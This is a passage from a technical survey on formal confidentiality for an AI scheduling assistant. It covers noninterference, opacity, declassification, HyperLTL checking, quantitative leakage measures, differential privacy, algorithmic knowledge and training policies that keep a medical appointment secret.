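Although there are infinitely many sequences, a proof can work with single steps. For each domain, the prover chooses which states count as looking alike and then shows three things. First, states that look alike to a domain return the same results for its actions. Second, if the same action is taken in two states that look alike to a domain, the resulting states also look alike to it. Third, an action never changes how the state looks to a domain that the action may not influence. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which Rushby proves by induction, shows that a machine with these properties is secure.

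Rushby points out that a system can follow every rule about who may read which file and still be obviously insecure. Noninterference avoids this problem because it constrains the effect on the observer, whatever the mechanism. A knowledge constraint has the same advantage over a ban on particular statements.

The definition can also be stated as a condition on pairs of sequences. Van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, requires the observer to see the same thing after any two sequences that are the same after purging. The condition is simpler for a program that has all its secrets from the start, as the scheduling assistant has the calendar. Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic (2011), in *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security*, require any two executions that start with the same public values to produce the same outputs.

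Policy A violates this requirement, because the assistant answers "busy" or "free" depending on the calendar. Policy B violates it too. An assistant that gave the same answer whatever the calendar contained would satisfy it, but its answers would be useless.

### Leaks through the branch not taken

A program can leak a secret h into a public variable l in two ways. The assignment l := h copies it, which is an explicit flow. The program

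> if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 0

copies nothing, but anyone who reads l learns whether h is zero. This is an implicit flow. Policy B contains one. For slots that are taken, a programmer could write it like this:

> reply := "busy, but I can move it"
>
> if medical then reply := "busy"
>
> send reply

Suppose a monitor follows the program as it runs. It labels a variable secret whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret, and it blocks any reply labeled secret. If the slot is medical, the program makes the second assignment, so the monitor labels the reply secret and blocks it. If the slot holds a work meeting, the program skips that assignment, so the monitor doesn't label the reply and lets the offer through. The colleague can therefore work out whether the slot is medical from whether she receives an offer.

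The monitor missed the flow because the flow came from an assignment that didn't run. An analysis of the program text covers both branches, so it would find the flow and could label the reply secret in either case. For a learned policy, the equivalent of the other branch is the reply the model would have given if the calendar had been different, and no line of code contains that reply.

### What termination-insensitive guarantees leave out

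Many analyses of program text don't check whether a program halts, so they can guarantee only a weaker property. In *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic*, Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale (2023) compare several such properties on small programs. Termination-insensitive confidentiality compares two executions only if both halt. A program that copies a secret into a public variable and then loops forever therefore satisfies it. An assistant that runs as a permanent service never halts either, so it would satisfy this property whatever it revealed.

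Progress-insensitive confidentiality covers programs that an observer watches as they run. It ignores only what she could learn by counting the outputs. A program that outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the secret number therefore passes, although she eventually learns the number. A program that counts down from the secret fails because the first output reveals it.

The count is ignored because leaking a long secret through it takes exponentially many outputs. A 30-bit number could take a billion. But one extra output is enough to leak a yes-or-no secret. Suppose every slot is taken, so an assistant always answers "busy". If it sent a second "busy" only when the slot was medical, anyone counting the messages could tell that the appointment was medical, yet the assistant would still satisfy a definition that ignores the count.

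The time between outputs can leak information too. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero without printing anything. Anyone who can time the program can estimate the number. To detect this leak, the specification's observation map has to include a clock.

### Declassification

A password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right, so strict noninterference would make it useless. Declassification is a deliberate exception for a stated fact φ. In Balliu and colleagues' version, two executions are required to produce the same outputs only when they start with the same public values and agree on φ.

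In the scheduling example, φ is whether the slot is free. That leaves only one pair of calendars to compare:

| Calendars compared | Do they agree on "free or not"? | Replies under policy A | Replies under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and work | yes | same | different |
| Medical and free | no | different, as allowed | different, as allowed |
| Work and free | no | different, as allowed | different, as allowed |

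Policy A satisfies noninterference once the specification releases "free or not". Policy B still fails because it gives a different reply for each of the three calendars, so it would pass only if the specification released everything the calendar could show.

The released fact has to match what the program reveals. Balliu and colleagues consider a program that outputs 1 if h is zero and 2 otherwise. The program is secure if the specification releases whether h is zero, but not if it instead releases whether h is negative, because neither 0 nor 1 is negative and they produce different outputs.

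An exception may also apply only at a certain time, and a condition on it can reveal information. In another example from the same paper, a program sells a piece of data. It may reveal the data once the customer has paid, and it may reveal the price only if the price is no higher than a public maximum. For higher prices, it prints "ok" instead of the amount paid. The customer can infer from "ok", as from a refusal, that the price is above the maximum. The specification must therefore also allow the program to reveal whether the price exceeds the maximum, even though nobody intended to disclose that.

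Some exceptions to noninterference concern who may release information. Rushby describes systems in which secret information may reach the public only through a trusted downgrader, such as a reviewer. The original definition of noninterference can't express this policy. Suppose an insider performs h, the downgrader performs d, and the insider performs h again. The original definition purges every action by someone who may not directly influence the public observer, which leaves only d. The observer may then learn nothing about either h, even if the downgrader meant to release the first one. Haigh and Young's 1987 repair keeps any action that a permitted chain of influence connects to the observer. This leaves hd, so the observer may learn about the first h but not the second.

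Van der Meyden shows that this repair permits too much. In the counterexample, two insiders act, and each has a separate downgrader. The public observer can learn which insider acted first, although the downgraders couldn't work this out even by combining what they know. Van der Meyden proposes a stricter test: whatever an observer knows about others should be distributed knowledge among those who may influence her, meaning that they could deduce it by combining all their information. A developer could apply the same test to a group of agents that are allowed to reach outsiders only through reviewers.

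### Opaque but not noninterfering

Policy A keeps the medical appointment opaque because "busy" could also mean a work meeting, but it violates strict noninterference because "free" reveals there is no appointment. Opacity is one-sided, meaning it imposes no condition on runs where the slot isn't medical, so it can hold where noninterference fails.

Declassification doesn't remove this difference. Under a third policy, the assistant says "I'll get back to you" about medical and free slots and offers to move work meetings. This policy also keeps the appointment opaque, because the vague reply could mean a free slot. But it fails noninterference even after the release of "free or not", since medical and work calendars produce different replies. Releasing instead whether the slot holds a work meeting would make the third policy pass and policy A fail.

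A release determines which situations must look alike, while opacity only requires that a secret situation look like at least one harmless situation. No released fact can express this one-sided constraint. For example, releasing whether the slot is medical lets an observer learn either answer, including the one the constraint forbids.

### Systems that make choices

So far, each calendar has produced exactly one reply. If the assistant chooses its wording at random, one calendar can produce several, and researchers have proposed different ways of comparing them:

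| Property | Question about pairs of executions |
|---|---|
| Observational determinism | If two executions start with the same public inputs, does the observer see the same thing in both? |
| Nondeducibility | Given the observer's view of one execution and the secret in another, is there an execution that combines them? |
| Generalized noninterference | Given the observer's view of one execution and the secret inputs of another, is there an execution that combines them? |
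| Separability | Given the observer's view of one execution and an insider's whole view of another, is there an execution that combines them? |

Sutherland defined nondeducibility in 1986 for any two views of a system. According to Halpern and O'Neill, generalized noninterference and separability are special cases of it. Observational determinism is stricter, since even an assistant with no secrets violates it if the assistant varies its greetings at random.

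The other properties can be too weak. In an example from Halpern and O'Neill, Bob types one of n words and the system shows it to Alice, except that a cosmic ray occasionally replaces it with a random word. Any word she sees is compatible with any word he could have typed, so she can deduce nothing for certain about what he typed. But with 1,000 words and a cosmic ray in 1% of cases, she can be 99% sure that the word she sees is the one he typed.

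Generalized noninterference also fails to stop an insider who wants to leak. In another system, the insider sees a random bit y at each step and then enters a bit of her own. The observer receives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Whatever she enters, the observer could receive either bit, so the system satisfies generalized noninterference. But because she sees y first, she can send a 0 by entering y and a 1 by entering the opposite bit, and so transmit any message.

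Wittbold and Johnson responded in 1990 with nondeducibility on strategies, which requires everything the observer might see to be compatible with every strategy the insider might follow. If the insider is an AI agent, its strategy is its policy. A specification that protects only the agent's inputs therefore assumes that the agent isn't trying to signal.

Nondeducibility is also symmetric, so if the colleague can deduce nothing about the assistant, the assistant can deduce nothing about her, which would stop it from reading her messages. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean concludes that nondeducibility is a theory of information sharing, not information flow. Halpern and O'Neill avoid the problem by protecting only part of an agent's state, so a specification can protect the calendar without restricting what the assistant learns from its messages.

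### Noninterference as a lack of knowledge

Total secrecy connects these comparisons to the definition of K. Let 𝒦ᵢ(r, m) be the set of points that agent i can't distinguish from (r, m). Agent j maintains total secrecy with respect to i if, for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′),

> 𝒦ᵢ(r, m) ∩ 𝒦ⱼ(r′, m′) ≠ ∅

This means every local state i could have is compatible with every local state j could have. Halpern and O'Neill prove that this condition holds exactly when i never knows any fact that depends only on j's state, except facts true at every point of the system.

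If both agents can see a clock, total secrecy is impossible, because i can rule out every state that j has only at other times. Halpern and O'Neill therefore also define synchronous secrecy, which compares only points at the same time. It corresponds closely to separability, and the version that protects only j's inputs corresponds to generalized noninterference. Describing secrecy in terms of facts also suggests a simple form of declassification, in which the designer lists the facts that i must not know and releases one by taking it off the list.

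Balliu and colleagues prove a similar result for programs. They write L for "the observer considers it possible", which is the same as ¬K¬, and G for "always". For fixed public inputs, their condition amounts to

> G ∀u. L(secret = u)

The observer must never be able to rule out any possible value of the secret. For deterministic programs, this condition is equivalent to noninterference. If the specification releases a fact φ, only the values that agree with the true value on φ have to remain possible.

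Noninterference concerns all pairs of executions, whereas L requires only that a matching execution exists. The two conditions are equivalent for deterministic programs because each combination of inputs has only one execution. If some execution with secret u looks the same, then every execution with that secret and the same public inputs does. The conditions can differ when a system is nondeterministic.

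*A Logic for Information Flow Analysis of Distributed Programs* (Balliu) considers systems in which several programs exchange messages, and compares what an observer knows before and after each step. The observer must still consider possible every sequence of secret events that she considered possible before the step. The same condition applies to observers who pool what they see. In one example, a program sends 0 to one observer and 1 to another. If a secret bit is 1, the messages may go out in either order, but if it is 0, the 0 always goes first. Neither observer alone learns anything about the bit. If they pool what they saw and find that the 1 went first, they know that the bit is 1.

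### Comparing two copies

Noninterference is a hyperproperty, as opacity is. Ordinary temporal logics describe one execution at a time, so they can't express either. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, introduced HyperLTL, whose formulas can refer to several executions at once. For a fixed question from the colleague, let see(π) be everything she sees in execution π. In simplified notation, noninterference with "free or not" released is

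> ∀π ∀π′. (free(π) ↔ free(π′)) → see(π) = see(π′)

and opacity of the medical appointment is

> ∀π ∃π′. medical(π) → (¬medical(π′) ∧ see(π) = see(π′))

The first formula applies to every pair of executions. The second requires every medical execution to have at least one harmless match. Koleini and colleagues use a two-sided version, in which every harmless execution also needs a medical match. Policy A fails that version because no medical execution matches "free".

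A checker can test the noninterference formula with an ordinary search through states. In this method, called self-composition, it runs two copies of the system side by side, starts them with calendars that agree on "free or not", and looks for a reachable pair of states where the colleague sees different things. A system with n states has at most n² pairs, so the search takes polynomial time. For policy B, the checker finds that the copy with a medical appointment answers "busy" and the copy with a work meeting makes the offer. It can give the developer both executions as evidence.

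Comparing two copies of the assistant isn't enough to check opacity. Suppose the assistant may respond to a work meeting by either answering "busy" or making the offer. One copy has a medical appointment and answers "busy", while the other has a work meeting and makes the offer. This mismatch doesn't show that opacity fails, because another execution with a work meeting would have answered "busy" too. The checker also can't choose the matching execution early, because two candidates may look the same for an hour before one stops matching. It has to track every candidate that still matches, as a state estimate does.

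Clarkson and colleagues show how this affects the memory needed for checking. For a fixed formula, checking observational determinism, with or without declassification, takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of the system's size. For generalized noninterference, which also requires a matching execution to exist, their algorithm takes polynomial memory. Their 2014 prototype checked both kinds of property on systems of up to ten states in about ten seconds but couldn't handle systems of around 1,000 states.

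Clarkson and colleagues prove that HyperLTL can also express a standard logic of time and knowledge for observers with perfect recall. The knowledge operator K becomes "for all executions that look the same to the observer", and ¬K becomes "there exists such an execution". The memory bound for checking a formula rises by an exponential with each additional switch between "for all" and "there exists".

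This explains why nested knowledge is sometimes no harder to check. "The teammate must not know whether the colleague knows if the slot is free" is ambiguous in English, but the earlier constraint ¬Kₜ(Kᵣ free ∨ Kᵣ ¬free) is precise. It requires that for every execution there is one that looks the same to the teammate and in which the colleague considers both answers possible. That takes only one switch, which fits the earlier result that high-order opacity is in the same complexity class as ordinary opacity. "The teammate must not know that the colleague is ignorant" takes two switches, because it requires an execution in which every alternative the colleague considers possible has the same answer.

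A tester who has no model of the agent can refute noninterference more easily than opacity. She can do so by changing the calendar, rerunning the assistant with the same random seed and getting a different reply. To refute opacity, she would have to show that no harmless calendar could have produced the reply, and no number of trial runs can prove that.

### When training removes behaviour

Engineers often begin with a loose design and remove options until one implementation remains. This process, called refinement, is safe for requirements such as "never send the address", because if none of the original behaviours broke the rule, none of the remaining ones will. According to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, it is well known that refinement tends not to preserve security properties.

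Clarkson and colleagues give an example in which removing some of a program's possible behaviours exposes a secret. The secret h is 0 or 1, and the program does one of three things: it copies h to the public variable l, sets l to 0, or sets l to 1. Either value of l is possible whatever h is, so an observer can't deduce h. If a programmer implements only the first option, the program does nothing it couldn't do before, but l now always equals h, so an observer can read the secret.

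Removing executions from a system preserves observational determinism, because if every pair of executions in the original system looks alike, so does every pair that remains. It may not preserve a condition of the form "for every execution there exists a match", since the match may be among the executions removed.

Training can remove behaviour in the same way. Suppose an assistant answers "busy" about half of all work meetings and offers to move the rest. At this stage, the medical appointment is opaque. The developer then rewards helpful replies until the assistant always makes the offer. The assistant now follows policy B, although it gives no reply that it couldn't have given before. A test only for new or forbidden replies would therefore not detect the problem.

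This can also happen without training. If the offer is slightly more likely than "busy", a developer who switches from random sampling to always choosing the most likely reply immediately produces policy B. A filter that keeps the most helpful of several generated replies could also produce policy B.

A proof of opacity for one version of a model therefore doesn't carry over to a later version, even if the later version does strictly less. Observational determinism would carry over in that case, but the assistant that sometimes makes the offer doesn't satisfy it to begin with. Training can also add behaviour, which can break either property. Letting the assistant look up only whether a slot is taken is more durable. As long as nothing else passes it the rest of the calendar entry, training cannot make its replies depend on the reason the slot is taken.

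### What each tool can express

In the forms described so far, none of the three tools can limit how well an observer guesses. They also differ in which exact constraints they can express:

| Tool | Easy to state | Impossible to state in the basic form |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic epistemic logic | What a particular message teaches each listener. What people know about one another's knowledge. With norms added, permissions and duties to inform. | A requirement on conversations of every possible length. |
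| Opacity | A one-sided secret that must stay hidden in every run. Secrets about the past or the future. | A duty to inform, which needs diagnosability. Knowledge about knowledge, which needs high-order opacity. Which harmless explanation must remain possible. |
| Noninterference | That secret inputs have no effect on what the observer sees, apart from listed exceptions. | A one-sided secret. A duty to inform. Knowledge about knowledge. |

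## Measuring leakage and modelling limited observers

As the cosmic-ray example showed, an observer can be almost certain of a secret that she can never prove. Shi and colleagues describe an opaque system with two runs that look the same, a secret one with probability 0.99 and a harmless one with probability 0.01. To rule this out, a specification has to limit how probable the observer can find the secret, as well as prevent her from being certain of it.

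Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas (2013) distinguish two measures of leakage in *Quantifying Opacity*. The first is how often a program reveals its secret outright. A program that does so in 1% of runs isn't opaque, but its owner may still consider it safe enough. The second is how strongly observations suggest a secret without proving it.

### Probabilistic secrecy

The strictest limit is that observations should not change the secret's probability at all. Halpern and O'Neill call this probabilistic secrecy. In simplified notation, it requires that for every value s of the secret and any two observations o and o′,

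> P(secret = s | o) = P(secret = s | o′)

This condition rules out their cosmic-ray system.

Policy A doesn't satisfy probabilistic secrecy. The probability of a medical appointment starts at 0.1, rises to 1/6 after "busy" and falls to zero after "free". Any assistant that says "free" only when it is true will fail in the same way. Probabilistic secrecy is therefore as impractical here as strict noninterference, and the designer needs a way to measure the change in probability and has to decide how large a change to accept.

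### Entropy and the best guess

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

> H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Whether the Thursday slot is medical has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the colleague can already be fairly confident that it isn't. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains once she has observed Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

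> I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Under policy A, she hears "free" with probability 0.4 and then has no uncertainty about whether the slot is medical. She hears "busy" with probability 0.6 and then has 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The conditional entropy is therefore 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, and the policy leaks about 0.08 bits.

The reply "busy" increases her uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.65 bits, because 1/6 is closer to even odds than 0.1 is. The whole reduction comes from "free", a reply that the constraint allows. Entropy falls when she becomes more certain either way, so measuring leakage by entropy counts learning that there is no medical appointment as a leak. Shi and colleagues, who train policies to keep conditional entropy high, point out this symmetry in their own definition.

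Another approach is to ask how often an observer would be right if she always made her best guess. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) gives the usual formulas for this probability before and after an observation:

> V(X) = maxₓ p(x)  V(X|Y) = Σ_y maxₓ p(x, y)

Before asking, the colleague's best guess is "not medical", which is right with probability 0.9. Under policy A, that is still her best guess after either reply. She is still right with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so by this measure the policy leaks nothing.

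Fano's inequality connects entropy with guessing. Let P_E be the probability that the observer guesses wrong, n the number of values the secret can have, and h(p) the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. Then

> h(P_E) + P_E log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(X|Y)

The more uncertainty remains, the more often even the best guesser must be wrong. For a yes-or-no secret, log₂(n − 1) is zero, so only the first term remains. Policy A leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty, which implies an error rate of at least 7.7%, and the actual rate is 10%.

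Shi and colleagues justify their use of entropy with a simplified version of Fano's inequality, P_E ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log(n − 1). This version is undefined for yes-or-no secrets, including the one in their own last-state problem, because the denominator is zero. The full inequality still supports their approach.

### Choosing a limit

The measures can rank policies in different orders. The table compares four assistants. One is the earlier assistant that offers to move nine out of ten work meetings and answers "busy" about the rest. Another answers "please ask in person" whatever the slot holds, except that for one in a hundred medical appointments it answers "at the doctor's".

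| | Policy A | Nine offers in ten | Policy B | Rare slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of "medical" after any reply | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional entropy (0.47 bits at the start) | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.466 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.003 |
| Chance of a correct best guess (0.9 at the start) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.901 |
| Probability of certain disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

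A limit of 0.05 bits of mutual information would reject policy A, which never gives the appointment away, and accept the assistant that sometimes announces it. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information is an average, which suits an engineer who will use a communication channel many times. It is a poor measure of the risk to a secret when the attacker sees only one or a few outputs.

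*Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) describes two programs that show how mutual information can mislead as a measure of leakage. One prints a 64-bit secret in full about one time in eight and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the secret's last nine bits. The second is worse by mutual information, because it leaks 9 bits and the first leaks about 8.2 on average. But an attacker with one guess has a better than one-in-eight chance of getting the secret from the first program and a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance from the second.

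The best-guess measure has a different weakness, because it ignores any change in probability that leaves the best guess the same. Suppose an insurer raises a customer's premium whenever the probability of a medical appointment exceeds 15%. Under policy A, "busy" triggers the increase, even though "not medical" is still the best guess.

The measure also covers only one guess. For a random four-digit PIN, a program that reveals whether the PIN is even and a program that reveals whether it is 1234 both double the chance of guessing it in one try. But the average number of guesses needed, called guessing entropy in *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010), falls from about 5,000 to 2,500 with the first program and barely changes with the second.

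A designer can describe observers like the insurer with a gain function, which assigns a payoff to each combination of guess and secret. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) defines leakage as the increase in the observer's expected gain. The designer may not know what observers want or what they believed beforehand, but *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* reports a theorem that limits the leakage for every gain function at once. Policy A has two possible replies, so under the theorem a reply can at most double any observer's expected gain.

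These are still averages over replies. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure each reply y separately:

> ℓ(y) = log maxₓ P(x | y) / P(x)

This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which y can improve the chance of guessing the secret or any feature of it. For "busy" under policy A the factor is 1.67, and for "at the doctor's" it is 10. A limit on this measure for every reply would therefore catch the rare reply that reveals too much.

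For a personal secret like this one, the most direct limit applies to the first row of the table and keeps the probability of a medical appointment below some threshold after any reply. This allows "free" and rules out rare but complete disclosures. But the limit has to apply to the whole conversation. If the nine-in-ten assistant makes a new random choice each time, a colleague who asks about the same slot twice and hears "busy" both times can be 95% sure that the appointment is medical, and 99.5% sure after a third "busy".

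### How differential privacy differs

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. For any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's data, no set of answers may be much more likely with one than with the other:

> P(answer in A | x) ≤ e^ε P(answer in A | x′)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The definition doesn't depend on what the observer believed beforehand, whereas every figure in the table depends on the colleague's initial probabilities. The definition works well for statistics about many people, such as the number of employees who had medical appointments last month.

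Differential privacy suits an assistant that answers questions about one person less well. If the database is a single calendar entry, policy A fails for every ε, because "free" has probability 1 for a free slot and 0 for a medical one. The assistant could meet the definition with ε = 1.1 by giving the right answer three times in four and the wrong one otherwise, but it would then tell colleagues that a quarter of the taken slots were free. Shi et al. draw the same contrast between differential privacy, which adds noise to an output, and opacity, which depends on choosing behaviour that looks ambiguous.

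Differential privacy also permits some disclosures that a knowledge constraint would forbid. Saeidian and colleagues retell an example from Dwork and Naor, in which a database is used to publish the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer who already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can then work out her height. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a violation, because the observer would have learned her height even if the database had never included her. Dwork and Naor proved, under certain assumptions, that any useful release allows such a disclosure to an observer with the right background knowledge.

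Saeidian and colleagues respond by dividing information differently. A release may disclose what is true of almost any dataset drawn from the population, such as an average, but must protect details specific to the actual data. They prove that limiting pointwise maximal leakage achieves this whatever the observer believed beforehand. However, the designer must make assumptions about the true distribution of the data.

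### What a program can check

Limits on probability are harder to check than opacity when conversations can go on indefinitely. Yin distinguishes limits on the total probability that the observer ever becomes certain of the secret from limits on the secret's probability after every possible observation.

To check the total, a program builds the observer's state estimates, as it would for ordinary opacity. It then marks the estimates that lie inside the secret set and computes the probability that the system ever reaches one of them. For policy B, the only marked estimate after a reply is {M₁}, which the system reaches with probability 0.1.

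To check the limit after every observation, the program has to track how likely each state is, and there may be infinitely many combinations of probabilities. In an example from Lefaucheux's *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems*, a system moves with equal probability to a harmless state or a secret one, and both look like *a* to the observer. At each further step, the harmless state produces another *a* with probability 1/2, and the secret state with probability 1/3.

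After two, three and four *a*'s, the probability of the secret state is 1/2, 2/5 and 4/13 respectively. It keeps falling, so it never repeats, even though the set of possible states stays the same. By contrast, the total probability of certain disclosure is easy to compute. Only the secret state can lead to the observation *c*, and it eventually does so with probability 1/2, so the total is 1/4.

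Lefaucheux reports that the general problem is undecidable even for Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the current state and chance. When runs have unlimited length, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the observer has some chance of becoming more than 1 − ε confident of the secret, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. If a conversation can have at most 20 messages, a program can in principle compute the observer's confidence after every possible sequence, though the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length.

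The problem becomes decidable if the designer instead asks for the probability that the secret occurs and the observer's confidence in it approaches 100% as she keeps watching. Lefaucheux proves that checking whether this probability exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, as is checking ordinary opacity. The check would detect the leak from repeatedly asking the nine-in-ten assistant the same question, but it would miss a system that leaves the observer 99% confident forever.

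Leakage is harder to measure when it depends on the agent's own choices. *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes* (Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder, 2014) computes the highest probability, under any policy, that the observer becomes certain of the secret, as if the agent were cooperating with the observer. If the agent can see the exact state of the system, this takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the secret's description. If the agent sees only part of the state, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the probability exceeds a given threshold. A developer who has already fixed a finite-memory policy can avoid this problem, because the policy and the system together form a Markov chain.

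### Encrypted messages

All these measures assume an observer with unlimited reasoning power. Suppose the assistant sends the appointment to its user's phone, encrypted with the phone's public key, and the colleague intercepts the message. Only one original message could have produced that ciphertext, so every run that the colleague can't distinguish from the actual one contains the same original message, and K(medical) is true. By this definition she knows about the appointment, although decrypting the message would take far more computing power than she has.

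Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Privacy by Design* (Antignac and Le Métayer, 2014) describes the same difficulty with hashes, which are short codes computed from data. A company may publish a hash so that others can't see the original value, but standard logics of knowledge can treat the value as known. A constraint stated with K would therefore forbid most encrypted communication. It would also let a sender fulfil a duty to warn someone by sending a warning that the recipient can't decrypt.

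Ordinary entropy has the same defect. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) considers a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long string. If the key has 256 bits and the string has a million, the string's entropy is at most 256 bits, because the key determines the whole string. But no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the string from a million coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues define a time-bounded entropy, which takes into account only the patterns an observer can find within a given running time, and prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length.

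Cryptographers have used a similar idea for longer. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) traces it to work by Håstad and colleagues in 1999, which compares sources of data by whether an efficient algorithm can tell them apart. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) describes pairs of quantum states whose difference is infinite by the standard measure but zero for an observer with limited computing power.

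These guarantees depend on unproven assumptions. Finzi and colleagues' result requires pseudorandom generators, which exist only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

### Knowledge as what an observer can compute

Logicians have proposed replacing K with an operator X for algorithmic knowledge. Each observer r has an algorithm, and Xᵣφ is true when that algorithm returns "yes" for φ. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* describes how Halpern and Pucella used this in 2002 to represent the Dolev-Yao adversary, a standard model of an attacker. This attacker reads every message on a network and can take messages apart, but can decrypt them only with keys it holds. Its algorithm returns "yes" for "the attacker has message m" exactly when these steps can produce m from what the attacker has intercepted and the keys it started with.

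The two operators are useful together. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* uses K for what follows from an agent's observations and X for what an adversary can work out. For the scheduling assistant a and the colleague r, the constraint

> Kₐ¬Xᵣ medical

requires the assistant to be certain that the colleague can't compute the secret.

Antignac and Le Métayer built a logic of this kind for designing systems that handle personal data. Their K follows the usual rules. For X, the designer lists the deductions each party may make, and X covers only what the party can derive using them. For example, a party that receives a proof it can check may conclude that the proved statement is true.

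One deduction uses a hash that lets anyone combine the hashes of two numbers to get the hash of their sum. An electricity company could use it to check a household's total consumption against hashes of the individual readings, without receiving the readings. The designer can write ¬has for a reading that the company must not obtain and X for an equation that it must be able to verify.

The main weakness of these logics is that they rely on the designer's model of the observer. If the designer overlooks a method of inference, the secret counts as safe even when the observer could use that method to learn it. This is an easy mistake to make with a yes-or-no secret. The Dolev-Yao rules determine whether an attacker can obtain a message, but the colleague already has the word "medical" and only needs to find out whether the assistant sent it. If the same word always produces the same ciphertext,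 she can encrypt "medical" with the public key and compare the result with the ciphertext the assistant sent.

Antignac and Le Métayer's rules can represent that attack on a hash, since one of them is that equal hashes imply equal original values. But the designer has to specify that the colleague can make the comparison.

The logics also offer limited help with proofs. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* aims to represent a wide range of adversaries and leaves aside techniques for proving that a protocol is secure against them. An observer's algorithm may also be wrong. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* notes that an algorithm can answer "yes" to both a statement and its negation and still accurately describe how somebody with limited resources reasons. When the algorithm can be wrong, X describes belief rather than knowledge.

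### Observers who get stronger

A limit based on what observers can compute today may fail later. Finzi and colleagues point out that what looks random and what looks structured depends on an observer's computing power. An observer who keeps old messages can analyse them again with better tools, so a reply that complied with ¬X when the assistant sent it may reveal the secret years later. A constraint stated with K doesn't have this problem, because it assumes the strongest possible reasoner.

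Cryptographic limits are more durable than limits based on human ability. A proof that encryption is secure covers every efficient algorithm, including ones nobody has invented, as long as its mathematical assumptions hold. No comparable proof shows that a colleague will fail to connect a low-sugar breakfast with diabetes, and she can give the conversation to a language model and ask what it implies. The guessing rates in *InferPriv* describe one guesser, and a stronger one might infer more.

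For prohibitions, a cautious specification can keep K for plain replies and make an exception only for encryption, by defining the observation map so that the observer sees an encrypted message's length and timing but not its ciphertext. The designer then has to choose encryption that stays secure for as long as the secret matters, which for a medical history may be a lifetime. An encrypted message should count toward a duty to inform only if the recipient has the key. Yin lists attackers with limited computing power among the open problems for opacity, so designers who want a more realistic observer than K's ideal reasoner have few established methods.

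## Training and verifying neural policies

Checks for opacity and noninterference start from a description of what the agent does in every situation. A learned policy doesn't come with such a description, because its behaviour depends on parameters adjusted during training and nobody chose its replies individually. A developer therefore has to train the policy to keep a secret and prove that the trained policy keeps it, and these two tasks call for different methods.

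### Training against an informed observer

Shi and colleagues' training method starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent sees the state. The observer sees neither the state nor the action, but in each state s she receives a signal o with probability E(o | s). She knows P, E and the agent's policy.

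The policy π_θ gives the probability of each action in each state, where θ stands for the numbers that training can adjust. Let Z be 1 if the system is in a secret state at the end and 0 if it isn't, and let Y be the sequence of signals the observer has received. The training problem is

> maximise H(Z | Y) subject to V(θ) ≥ ζ

H(Z | Y) is the conditional entropy, the observer's average remaining uncertainty. V(θ) is the agent's expected total reward, and ζ is a floor that keeps the agent useful.

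The floor largely determines how much leaks. Suppose the scheduling assistant earns 1 whenever it offers to move a work meeting, so that policy B earns 0.5 on average. With a floor of 0.25, the assistant has to make the offer for half of the work meetings, and the colleague keeps at most 0.30 bits of uncertainty about whether the slot is medical. With a floor of 0.45, it has to make the offer for nine in ten work meetings, which leaves at most 0.14 bits. With a floor of 0.5, it has to follow policy B, which leaves no uncertainty.

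These figures assume that the assistant can't make the offer for a medical appointment. If it can, training can find a better solution, which is to make the offer for every taken slot. The colleague then can't tell medical appointments from work meetings and keeps 0.39 bits of uncertainty, as under policy A, while the assistant still earns 0.5. But some of the offers are false, and the objective doesn't penalize them. The designer has to rule out the offer for medical appointments or add a penalty for false offers.

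### Computing the gradient

Training usually changes θ a little at a time along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms compute this gradient for objectives that are sums of rewards earned at each time step. Conditional entropy isn't such a sum, because how much one signal reveals depends on all the others.

Shi and colleagues therefore compute the gradient from the observer's point of view. To her, the agent and its environment form a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between states she can't see and emits signals she can. For each signal o, a program builds a matrix with the entries

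> A_o[i, j] = E(o | j) · Σₐ P(i | j, a) π_θ(a | j)

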